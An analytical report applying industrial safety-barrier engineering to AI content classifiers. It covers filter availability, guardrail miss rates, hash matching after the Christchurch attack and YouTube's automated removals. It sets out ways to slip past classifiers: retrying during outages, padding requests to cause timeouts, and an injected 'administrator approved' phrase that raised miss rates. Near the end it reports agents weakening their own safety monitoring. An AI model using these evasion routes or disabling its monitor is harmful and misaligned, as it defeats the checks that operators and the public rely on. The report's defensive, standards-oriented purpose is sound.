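Companies use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The service's content filter uses several classifiers to check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other things. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, by default "your request still completes without content filtering", according to the April 2026 wording of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. *Content filtering*, an October 2024 version of the page, describes this behaviour in nearly the same words.

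When the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's software receives HTTP status 400, which signals an error. When the filter has not run, the software receives status 200, the ordinary code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results, with a message that the contents are not filtered. Microsoft recommends checking for this entry. Without that check, the filter can fail unnoticed. A developer who checks can withhold the answer, which makes the barrier fail closed, but if the answer is streamed, some of the text may already have been shown.

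API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents the opposite default. API7's gateway passes requests from a company's software to AI models and can have Microsoft's content-safety service check the text. If that service fails or times out, the gateway blocks the request unless the company changes the setting.

The gateway splits long text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters and checks them one after another, so longer documents need more calls, any of which can fail. If each call succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a 200,000-character document, which needs 20 calls, has a 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, chance that all of them succeed.

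Microsoft's contractual uptime figure does not cover the Azure filter. The service level agreement for its online services (Microsoft, 2025) lets customers claim back part of their fees if the models' uptime falls below 99.9%, but its list of services has no separate entry for the filter. Uptime is 100% minus the average share of requests that return an error code. An unfiltered answer returns a success code and counts as uptime, so the models could score 100% even if the filter were down for the whole month.

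Microsoft does set performance thresholds for another classifier in the same agreement, the spam filter in its Exchange Online email service. Customers can claim credits if the filter detects less than 99% of spam for more than a quarter of the billing period, or if it wrongly marks legitimate business messages as spam at a rate of more than 1 in 250,000 emails processed. The terms exclude mail that is mostly not in English. They also require customers to acknowledge that the classification of spam is subjective, so a contract can set thresholds even when the definition is disputed, at least for spam.

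The averaging method also affects the result. The agreement for the models weights every minute equally, whether ten requests arrived in it or ten thousand. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns that when an agreement averages over several copies of a service, the working copies can offset the failed ones.

### What 98% means at 10 million requests a day

The firewater pump in NOPSEMA's example was 98% available. A classifier with the same availability would be down for an average of about 29 minutes a day. On a service with 10 million requests a day, spread evenly, 200,000 would arrive in that time. If the barrier fails open, they all go unscreened, and if it fails closed, the service refuses them all. If the outage came when traffic was twice the average, it would affect 400,000 requests, although availability would still be 98%. Even at 99.9% availability, 10,000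 requests would be affected on an average day.

A fire pump could be out of service for 175 hours a year without a fire starting in those hours. Harmful requests reach a busy service all the time, so some will arrive while its classifier is down.

Downtime changes the error rates of the whole barrier. Write *A* for availability, *m* for the miss rate while the classifier is running and *f* for the false-block rate. Then

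overall miss rate if it fails open = *Am* + (1 − *A*)

overall false-block rate if it fails closed = *Af* + (1 − *A*).

The table applies this to the classifier from the earlier invented example, which has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. The service again receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in every 100 is harmful.

| | Harmful requests let through | Overall miss rate | Harmless requests refused | Overall false-block rate |
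|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always available | 10,000 | 10% | 99,000 | 1% |
| 98% available, fails open | 11,800 | 11.8% | 97,020 | 0.98% |
| 98% available, fails closed | 9,800 | 9.8% | 295,020 | 2.98% |

Failing closed instead of open stops 2,000 more harmful requests a day but refuses 198,000 more harmless ones, or 99 for every harmful one. That ratio depends only on how common harmful requests are. At this ratio, failing closed is better if letting one harmful request through is more than 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. This is probably true for chemical weapons but probably not for swearing, so it makes sense to decide whether to fail open or closed separately for each hazard.

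Downtime matters more for a good classifier than for a poor one. If a classifier misses only 1% of harmful requests while running and fails open during outages, 98% availability would nearly triple its overall miss rate, to 2.98%.

### Up, but not working

These calculations assume that the operator knows when the classifier is down. But a classifier can fail to perform its function while the service around it keeps responding, for example if it is running an old model, using the wrong threshold or receiving only part of the traffic.

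A misleading label can lead to a wrong threshold. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails, which are configurable sets of these filters, describes the "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above. That makes it the strictest of the three active settings, but the overview labels it "least restrictive". "High" flags only the most severe content but is labeled "most restrictive". An administrator who trusted the labels could choose the weakest setting while trying to get the strongest, and the filter would let through content that the company meant to stop, even though it was running correctly.

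Coverage can have gaps too. The guardrails do not apply to audio models such as Whisper. Some preview controls have no effect on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks user input and the final answer for violence, but not what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them.

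An operator who knows about such a gap can write it into the functional requirement as a limit on the barrier's coverage, and add another barrier if necessary. If the operator believes the classifier screens everything, the gap should count as unavailability.

According to Cloudflare's account of the November outage, its email security service kept delivering mail but temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation data. Spam detection became less accurate, and some detections based on domain age did not trigger. Checking only whether mail was arriving would not have revealed the problem. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. Moderation classifiers can lose a data source in the same way, although most have a broader task than a spam filter.

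Counting items is a better way to measure a classifier's availability than counting minutes. Availability would be the share of items passing through the service that received a valid score from a current model, with the right threshold and a working action. The total number of items has to come from the traffic logs, because the classifier has no record of items that never reached it.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is up 99.9% of the time, 3% of traffic takes a route that skips it, and the threshold is wrong on one day in 30. If these faults are unrelated, its availability is 0.999 × 0.97 × 29/30, or about 93.7%, although an ordinary uptime report would still show 99.9%.

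Operators can also send known harmful test items through every route at short intervals, much as an offshore crew tests a standby pump. Monitoring the scores would also help. The error logs of Cloudflare's older proxy might have looked normal during the outage, but a score of zero for every visitor would have been easy to notice.

### Trying until the barrier is down

The calculation for 98% availability also assumed that harmful requests are equally common whether the barrier is up or down, but a person who wants to misuse a system can keep trying until the barrier is down. Offshore engineers usually make the same assumption about equipment. It is reasonable there because a gas leak is usually no more likely when the fire pump is under repair, although maintenance work can cause a leak while a barrier is out of service for the same job.

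Suppose that a filter fails open and that each request has an unrelated 2% chance of going unscreened, perhaps because the filter times out. After *n* attempts, the chance that at least one has gone unscreened is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a classifier is available 98% of the time and its downtime is scattered at random, the chance that at least one of an attacker's requests arrives while it is down is 51% after 35 attempts, 87% after 100 and 99% after 228. At 99.9% availability, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance, which is still easy with a script. If the 2% downtime instead comes as one 29-minute outage a day, rapid retries are useless, but a request every 25 minutes is certain to land in the outage.

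A harmful request that is not screened may still fail because the model may refuse it, although in Anthropic's 2025 tests the model without classifiers blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts. Microsoft also monitors Azure OpenAI for signs of abuse, separately from the filter. However, dishonest developers could learn that an answer was unfiltered from the same error entry that alerts honest ones.

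Timeouts are a particular concern because the sender may be able to cause them. With API7's gateway, checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of chunks. If a filter failed open after a fixed deadline, a sender might be able to bypass it by padding a request with harmless text. It is unclear whether this would work on Azure, but it would be easy to test.

Failing closed removes the reward for waiting for an outage, since retries during one are refused too. But it gives anyone who wants to shut the service down a reason to overload the classifier. An operator could compromise by letting most traffic through during an outage while refusing accounts the classifier had recently blocked. That would stop someone who had been probing from a single account, but not someone who kept opening new ones.

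Another option is to screen the missed items later. This works fairly well for a social platform, which can take a post down an hour late, but not for a chatbot, because the user has already read the answer. Where a single answer could do serious harm, the standard should limit both the percentage of downtime and the number of unscreened requests one account can make during an outage. For the worst hazards, that number may have to be zero.

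## Reliability: one guardrail model tested on two kinds of input

Even when a classifier is running, checks all the traffic and uses the right threshold, it lets some harmful items through. The share it misses depends heavily on what people send it. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), the same guardrail model missed 15% of the harmful items in one set of inputs and 46% in another.

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs. The model tested here, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, screens for unsafe content. Ray used it for a somewhat different task, checking an AI agent's actions before they happen, because an agent cannot take back an email or a bank transfer. The model output only "safe" or "unsafe", so Ray had no threshold to adjust.

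| Test set | Contents | Harmful items flagged | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curated | 60 tool calls, harmful and harmless | 85% | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions | 54% | 46% | 10% |

A tool call is a command an agent uses to send an email, move money or edit a file. The harmful calls in the curated set include destructive actions, breaches of a stated policy (such as emailing personal data to someone not on an approved list) and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey it.

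AgentDojo is a public test suite for such attacks. Its 35 harmful items are the goals of the injections, and its 97 harmless ones are ordinary user tasks. The model flagged 19 of the 35 harmful items. Ray concludes that a list of harmful content carries over only partly to the rules an agent must obey, and that the label "guardrail" doesn't show how well a model will detect the kind of violation a buyer is concerned with.

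The 54% comes from 35 harmful items, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 38% to 70%. The gap between the two sets is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 31 points.

Some of the 16 misses may be due to missing information rather than poor judgement, because Ray gave the model the text of each instruction without its source. An instruction to pay a bill, for example, is harmless if it comes from the account holder but harmful if it comes from a stranger's email. In a separate experiment, Ray built 123 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. A model that saw only the action could not have told them apart. When given the source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model gave both cases the same score in 108.

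*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) helps to decide whether a miss belongs under functionality or reliability. It describes how safety engineers, especially in the car industry, used to assume that a system was safe when it worked as intended, but have begun to ask whether it is. A guardrail that never receives the source of an instruction can work as designed and still pass an injection, which is a gap in its function. A workable rule is to count a miss against reliability only if the functional requirement lists that kind of item.

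### A larger comparison

Ray, who reports no specific funding, tested Llama Guard on fewer than 200 items. A larger comparison from 2026, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B and a range of other models on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guardrail models are among those compared. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

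The prompts come from three very different public datasets. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 prompts that real users sent to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 450 handwritten prompts, 250 of which are safe but contain words common in dangerous requests. The other 1,699 come from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written examples.

The headline result for each model is its F1 score, averaged over the three datasets with equal weight. F1 combines both kinds of error into one number:

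F1 = 2*S* / (2*S* + *B* + *M*),

where *S* is the number of harmful items stopped, *B* the number of false blocks and *M* the number of misses. The score depends on how common harmful items are, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. A classifier with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate has an F1 of 0.94 if half the items are harmful, but only 0.62 if one in a hundred is. F1 is reasonable for ranking models on the same data, but it would be a poor requirement in a performance standard. Artificial Analysis also charts the share of harmful items caught and the share of safe items allowed, and lets readers switch between datasets. Those are the figures an operator needs.

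### Hidden faults and the test interval

For equipment on standby, engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand from how often faults occur and how long they stay hidden. The main reference is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* sets out the standard's definitions.

Suppose that a shutdown valve develops hidden faults at random, at a constant rate *λ*, and that a crew tests it at intervals of *τ* and repairs whatever it finds. Just after a test, the valve works. At time *t* after the test, the chance that it has failed unnoticed is

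1 − e^(−*λt*) ≈ *λt*,

as long as *λt* is small. This chance climbs until the next test and then drops back to zero, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. A demand could come at any moment, so the relevant figure is the average over the interval:

(1/*τ*) ∫ *λt* d*t* (from 0 to *τ*) = *λτ*/2.

With *λ* = 0.02 a year and a yearly test, the average is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, so the valve fails on about 1 demand in 100. Testing every six months would halve that to 0.005 without improving the valve itself. The formula assumes that the test finds every fault and that testing and repair take no time. IEC 61508 also allows for failures that the demand itself causes, which a test beforehand cannot detect. These failures add a constant to the average that more frequent testing does not reduce.

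The standard groups the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for rare demands and another for frequent or continuous ones.

| Level | Rare demand: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
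| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Demand counts as rare if it comes no more than once a year. If the valve has to close once in ten years and fails on 1 demand in 100, it will leave the installation unprotected about once in 1,000 years. If demand is continuous, a new fault causes harm long before the next test, so testing hardly helps. Dangerous failures then occur at roughly the same rate as faults, here once in 50 years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The second scale therefore uses an hourly rate.

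A classifier on a busy service faces demands all the time, but the hourly scale fits it badly. In the invented service with 10 million requests a day, 1 in 100 of them harmful, and a miss rate of 10%, the classifier faces about 4,170 harmful requests an hour and misses about 417. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so to qualify, the classifier could miss no more than about 1 harmful request in 400 million. The scale suits functions whose failure leads fairly directly to a serious accident, and missing a harmful message usually does not.

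The scale for rare demand at least uses the right unit, failures per demand. Llama Guard's 15% failure rate on the curated set is too high even for SIL 1 on that scale.

### The same weights, a different miss rate

The formula *λτ*/2 does not apply to a classifier's misses, because the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not corrode or stick. No faults build up between tests, so testing more often does not lower the miss rate. The servers that run the model do break down, but that affects availability.

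IEC 61508 divides failures into random ones, which occur only in hardware, and systematic ones, which come from faults such as design errors and recur whenever the same conditions do. It classes every software failure as systematic. A classifier with fixed settings fails nearly as consistently as other software, so a message it misses once will normally get past it again.

Results can vary slightly between identical runs. Ray ran 389 attacks on an AI agent twice with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero. Without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded in one run and 38 in the other. With a guardrail, the counts were 4 and 9. Ray attributes the variation to the system that served the models. Each attack involved many steps, so small differences could grow. A single classification should vary less, and mainly when its score is close to the threshold.

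The randomness in a miss rate comes mostly from the choice of input. Statisticians picture this as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an input and has a fixed colour, black if the program fails on it and white if it doesn't, so only the draw is random. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* traces the idea through more than forty years of software engineering, including its use on protection systems for British nuclear power plants. In symbols,

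miss rate = Σ *D*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *D*(*x*) is the share of harmful inputs that are *x*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier misses *x* and 0 if it catches it. The classifier determines *f*, and the people who send the inputs determine *D*. In Ray's two tests *f* was the same, but the miss rate tripled because *D* changed. If 80% of harmful inputs resembled the curated calls and 20% the AgentDojo instructions, Llama Guard's miss rate would be about 21%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 40%.

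A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular model and a stated set of inputs, and it needs to be measured again when either changes. The inputs change as users change what they send. The model changes whenever its developer retrains it, and the retrained model counts statistically as a new item rather than a repaired one.

The equipment measure would also badly mislead an operator who applied it to a classifier. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the average probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508 measures how much of the time an item is unable to respond. Software that responds with a wrong answer still counts as available, so a copy of Llama Guard that never went down would have a probability of failure on demand of zero while it let through 46% of the injected instructions. A standard for a classifier should use the miss rate instead.

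### Three hundred samples, ten attempts

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent harmful samples include no miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at *n* = 299. So if a tester draws about 300 harmful items at random and the classifier catches them all, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A table in an annex to IEC 61508 gives the same figure of 300, and 460 for 99% confidence. Showing a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. If the classifier misses one item, the tester needs 473 samples to claim a miss rate below 1% with the same 95% confidence.

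The samples have to be independent, and 300 paraphrases of one request are closer to a single sample. The claim also covers only the kind of input sampled. If 15 of the 300 items were in Welsh, catching all 15 would show only that the miss rate for Welsh is below 18%. Even if Llama Guard had caught all 35 injected instructions, the result would have shown only that its miss rate for such instructions was below about 8%.

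Ray ran into this limit when setting thresholds for 23 models on the AgentDojo instructions. The method uses harmful examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate within a target. For a target of 5% it needs at least 19 harmful examples, but half of the 35 had to be kept for testing, which left too few. For every model, the only threshold the method could justify was one that blocked everything.

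A miss rate for single items also understates what a persistent person can achieve. By the same formula as for downtime, the chance that at least one of *n* different, independent attempts gets past a classifier with miss rate *m* is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

At a miss rate of 15%, ten attempts give an 80% chance. At 46%, three attempts give 84%. To hold the chance over ten attempts to 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, and it would take some 3,000 samples without a miss to support that claim. (A second classifier would help only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.)

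Resubmitting an identical input leaves the chance of getting through at 15%, because a classifier that blocked it once will normally block it again. A sticking valve, by contrast, might close on the second try. Resubmitting a prompt can raise the chance if the classifier screens a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot may write a different answer each time, which gives the classifier a new input.

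Real attempts are rarely independent. Ten rewordings of one question have a lot in common, so a classifier may catch them all or miss them all, depending on whether it recognises the topic. This tends to bring the chance that at least one gets through below 80%. But a person who learns from each refusal could do better than 80%.

The barrier can also create demands, which closing an offshore valve does not usually do. In Ray's repeat of the 389 attacks, 34 succeeded only without the guardrail, but 5 succeeded only with it, because a blocked action led the agent to take another path.

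### Can a systematic failure have a probability?

All of these calculations give a probability to a systematic failure, which some safety engineers think is a mistake. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out that software does not corrode or fatigue, and they object to treating its runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with the same chance of success each time.

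One of their examples is a program whose counter holds numbers up to 65,535 and then wraps round to zero, producing a wrong output. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. In both cases, a long clean record would have inspired confidence just before the failure.

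Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on disciplined development and checking, as the aviation industry does. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, does not let safety assessors use software failure rates as they use hardware failure rates. Daniels and Tudor also list conditions that any statistical claim must meet: the software must not change during the test, the claim must apply only to the version tested, and the pattern of use must stay the same.

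Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-year case is a textbook sampling error. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, its test must cover the dates on which people will use it. They accept that a constant probability is sometimes the wrong model, but say that more general models exist for those cases. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the examples don't meet the conditions for using the Bernoulli model, so they cannot show that it is flawed.

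The main practical evidence on this side comes from the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Its target was no more than 1 failure per 1,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the formula above, demonstrating it with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that Daniels and Tudor make a statistical argument themselves when they cite nearly 30 years of good service under the aviation standard.

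Both sides agree that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates before a system enters service. For some aircraft failures the requirement is a probability on the order of one in a billion, and nobody can run enough tests to show that.

IEC 61508 takes both a non-numerical and a statistical approach to software reliability. Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the standard deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures and instead rates an item's "systematic capability", a non-numerical judgement of its suitability for a given SIL. Yet the annex with the table of 300 demands provides a statistical method for assessing existing software. A proposed revision of that annex has reopened the argument. In the mailing-list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin recounts an Australian assessor's objection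 that software execution is deterministic and therefore not random.

The standards are even less settled for learned models. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) warns that the performance of machine learning is difficult to guarantee, and that a model will be wrong about important cases missing from its training data. It adds that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts from what the testers checked. The document has a clause on statistical evaluation but no binding requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical methods could in theory fill the gap but remain controversial.

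ISO and IEC are working on a fuller series, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope as including machine learning, the use of AI within safety functions, and the effect of security threats on safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

For classifiers, the statistical side has the stronger case, partly because the alternative is weak. Disciplined development gives confidence in conventional software because engineers can understand the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding currently infeasible for machine learning. They also say that testing alone is not enough when very high confidence is needed, so they recommend trusting learned components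 as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems. But classifiers have miss rates of several per cent or more, and a few hundred samples are informative about rates that high. The counter example is also manageable if the tester treats a whole conversation as one input instead of testing each message without its history.

The condition that the pattern of use must stay the same is much harder to meet when people are trying to get past the classifier. Ray added the same 16-token phrase to each of the 35 injected instructions, claiming that an administrator had approved the action. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in that test. For the other three, the change was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Google's Gemma 2 9B went from missing 23% of the instructions to missing 80%. Each figure is a valid probability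 for its own set of inputs, but a larger sample of the original instructions would only have made the 23% estimate more precise.

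## Survivability: the Christchurch video and the copies that followed

The phrase that Ray added to the injected instructions raised most of the miss rates but did not change the models. An offshore fire, by contrast, may destroy the equipment meant to contain it. A shutdown valve, for example, has to cut off a fire's fuel while the fire burns around the valve. According to NOPSEMA, these valves typically have a fire rating under an industry standard such as API 607. In a fire test, a laboratory holds a valve in flames for a set period and measures how much leaks through. A rating therefore involves a load (the flames), a duration and a permitted loss of performance (the leak).

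Australian regulations require the operator to demonstrate that any equipment intended for use in an emergency is fit for that use. This includes the valve and the temporary refuge, which must hold for one hour to outlast a gas release.

A harmful post cannot physically damage a classifier as a fire can damage an offshore barrier, so it is unclear whether survivability applies to classifiers. The Christchurch case makes this easier to judge. Facebook's software missed a video of the mass murder, and the company then had to deal with the copies.

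### Seventeen minutes

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook was using AI to find videos likely to show suicide or other harmful acts, so that reviewers would see them sooner. Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, acknowledged in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) that this video did not trigger the company's automatic detection.

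Rosen explained that a detection system needs thousands of training examples, and videos of this kind are rare. A more sensitive system might also have flagged thousands of live streams of video games, which can look much like real shootings, and reviewers could then have missed the videos that mattered.

User reports were the backup, and they didn't work either. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended. For broadcasts that had already ended, Facebook fast-tracked only reports about suicide. This report gave another reason, so Facebook handled it under a different procedure. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the forum 8chan had already posted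 a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Some people asked whether Facebook should delay live video, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that there were millions of live broadcasts a day, and that a delay would also slow down user reports. The second point is convincing, at least for this case. A delay helps only if a person or a program flags the video before it goes out, and neither the viewers nor the software flagged this one during the broadcast.

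So far this is a failure of reliability. The software was meant to detect violent live videos, and it missed this one. The next day it was in the same condition as before the attack, and presumably just as likely to miss a similar video.

### One video, 800 versions

Facebook then hashed the original video, creating a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise similar-looking copies. Sonderby (2019) reports in *Update on New Zealand* that the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, before anyone could watch them, and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had reached the site.

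Matching differs slightly from classifying because it detects a known video instead of a kind of video. But it has the same parts, and its score is an upload's similarity to the original.

By these figures, at least one copy in five got past the matching, and the true share is higher if there were copies Facebook never found. Uploads averaged about 17 a second over the day, which is probably not many for a company of Facebook's size. Rosen attributes the misses to the variety of the copies. A core group kept editing the video to defeat detection, and websites looking for traffic re-cut it. Many other people unintentionally made it harder to match by filming a television or recording their own screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. In some, the picture had changed so much that the company turned to experimental software that matched the soundtrack.

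A rough model shows what an operator could do about this. Suppose that people upload a new version *r* times an hour and that the platform needs *T* hours to notice it and add its hash. If the existing hashes don't catch the new version, about

*r* × *T*

copies get through before matching begins to work on it. Spread over 800 versions, 300,000 copies come to 375 each. The real distribution was surely very uneven, and the hash of the original would have caught some versions from the start. Still, halving *T* would halve the number of copies that get through, even if the matching software itself got no better. An operator can also measure *T*, whereas nobody can list in advance all the ways in which people will alter a video.

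Facebook changed its rules to ban the video even when someone shared it to raise awareness or posted a segment from a news report. This made the job easier because neither software nor reviewers had to judge why somebody had posted a copy, which a fingerprint can't reveal. Facebook also removed posts by some people who wanted to condemn the attack. Offshore operators likewise accept some losses in an emergency that they would not accept on a normal day, such as the gas they burn off during blowdown.

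A later attack suggests that a fast response to the live video may achieve little by itself. In May 2022 a gunman killed 10 people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast it on Twitch, a live-streaming service. Twitch's barrier worked within Twitch, which cut the stream within two minutes of the start of the attack. But according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, copies on other sites soon had more than three million views, and Facebook left some links up for as long as nine hours. The group's figure counts views, so it is not comparable with Facebook's count of removed copies.

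### San Diego, seven years later

On 18 May 2026, two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego and then died themselves. They appear to have called themselves "sons" of the Christchurch gunman, and they also showed their attack live, though not to the public. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, the attackers were on a video call with another person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. That person seems to have used a second phone to show the call to someone on Discord, a chat platform, who recorded it. The recording later spread online, including on "gore" sites that admirers of mass shooters visit.

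At least three people watched the attack as it happened. One of them urged another to have someone call the police, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Facebook had a chance to detect the Christchurch broadcast but did not. The San Diego attackers used a private call, so there was no public broadcast to screen, and moderation on the big platforms could start only with the copies.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that each company can recognise videos the others have identified. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* traces the forum's emergency procedure back to Christchurch. GIFCT (2026) reports that it activated the procedure on the morning after the San Diego attack and ended it about 46 hours later. In that time, members added about 110 visually distinct items to the shared database.

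The most comparable figure for Christchurch is the 800 versions, which Facebook also shared through GIFCT. These counts don't show that the San Diego video spread only a seventh as far, because they leave out how many copies of each version there were and how many people saw them. They also depend on the matching software, since better software will treat more of the altered copies as the same item. The San Diego count includes images, while the Christchurch count covers only videos.

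GIFCT's data also covers only part of the internet. Its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 member platforms and about 2.4 million hashes, of which members added roughly 123,500 in 2025. But X (formerly Twitter), one of GIFCT's four founders, left that year. Copies on X, or on a gore site, may never appear in GIFCT's figures. The lower count could mean that the video spread less, that matching had improved or that more of the spread happened where GIFCT had no data, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

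The size of a surge is also hard to predict. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reports about 6 items for an attack in Montreal in June, about 42 for one in Rome in September, and only 3 for one in Bistrița, Romania, in October. A platform that planned for the average of these four 2026 incidents (about 40) would be badly unprepared for a surge the size of San Diego's, and even less prepared for one the size of Christchurch's.

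Surges have also come closer together. From December 2025 to October 2026, GIFCT activated its procedure for attacker-made content 11 times, six of them for incidents dated between 14 September and 21 October. It had activated the two older categories that this procedure replaced 12 times in more than six years, though the comparison is approximate because the criteria changed in September 2025. The response to Bistrița ended on the afternoon of 20 October, and the next incident on the list, in Kuching, Malaysia, is dated 21 October. A barrier that comes out of one surge with exhausted staff and a backlog may not be ready for the next.

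### YouTube without its reviewers

A classifier barrier can also lose the human reviewers it relies on while the model keeps running. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home. Normally its classifiers flagged videos and reviewers decided whether to remove them. With far fewer reviewers available, YouTube let the software remove more videos without a human check.

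Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 videos, of which 700 break the rules. If reviewers check them all and make no mistakes, the platform removes the 700 and keeps the other 300. Without reviewers, the platform can either remove all 1,000, including 300 by mistake, or remove only those with very high scores and leave many violations up. The classifier is equally accurate in each case, but a threshold that works well for choosing what people should review may be much too low for automatic removal.

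YouTube chose to risk removing too much content, particularly in areas such as violent extremism and child safety. Its 2020 transparency figures, rounded here, show what happened next.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

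Removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The comparison is imperfect because the first period includes the last two weeks of March, when the change had already begun, and because removals vary between quarters for other reasons. But the share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, as one would expect if the software was removing videos that a reviewer would have kept.

The number of mistaken removals is harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of the 11.4 million removals, and this is close to a minimum, since most people whose videos YouTube removed did not appeal. The true share is very unlikely to be as high as one half, the rate among appealed videos, because people have more reason to appeal when they think they are in the right. The figures also don't measure how many harmful videos YouTube missed.

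The appeals process mattered a great deal here because it still relied on people, and YouTube put extra resources into it. In effect, the company used some of its scarce reviewers to reverse mistaken removals instead of preventing them. This works tolerably for a video that can be restored a few days later, but it would be less useful to someone whose livestream or news report was worth watching only on the day.

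### When the monitored system can reach the monitor

Unlike a gas leak or an uploaded video, an AI agent might be able to deliberately switch off the system that monitors it or change that system's settings, if it has permission to edit files or run commands on the same computers. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

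Someone who evades a classifier by rewording a harmful request leaves the classifier unchanged, so the next request will face the same barrier. If an agent interferes with a monitor by turning it off or narrowing what it covers, every later action may go unchecked, including the actions of other agents. Such interference resembles fire damage to a valve more closely than a missed message does.

An agent that disables its monitor leaves the operator equally exposed whether it meant to escape supervision or only to speed up a routine task. The operator's requirement should therefore apply to the monitor's condition, regardless of the agent's motives. For example, the operator could deny every agent permission to change the monitor, and require a separate system, out of the agent's reach, to raise an alarm within a minute if the monitor stops receiving the agent's actions.

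### Has a classifier anything to survive?

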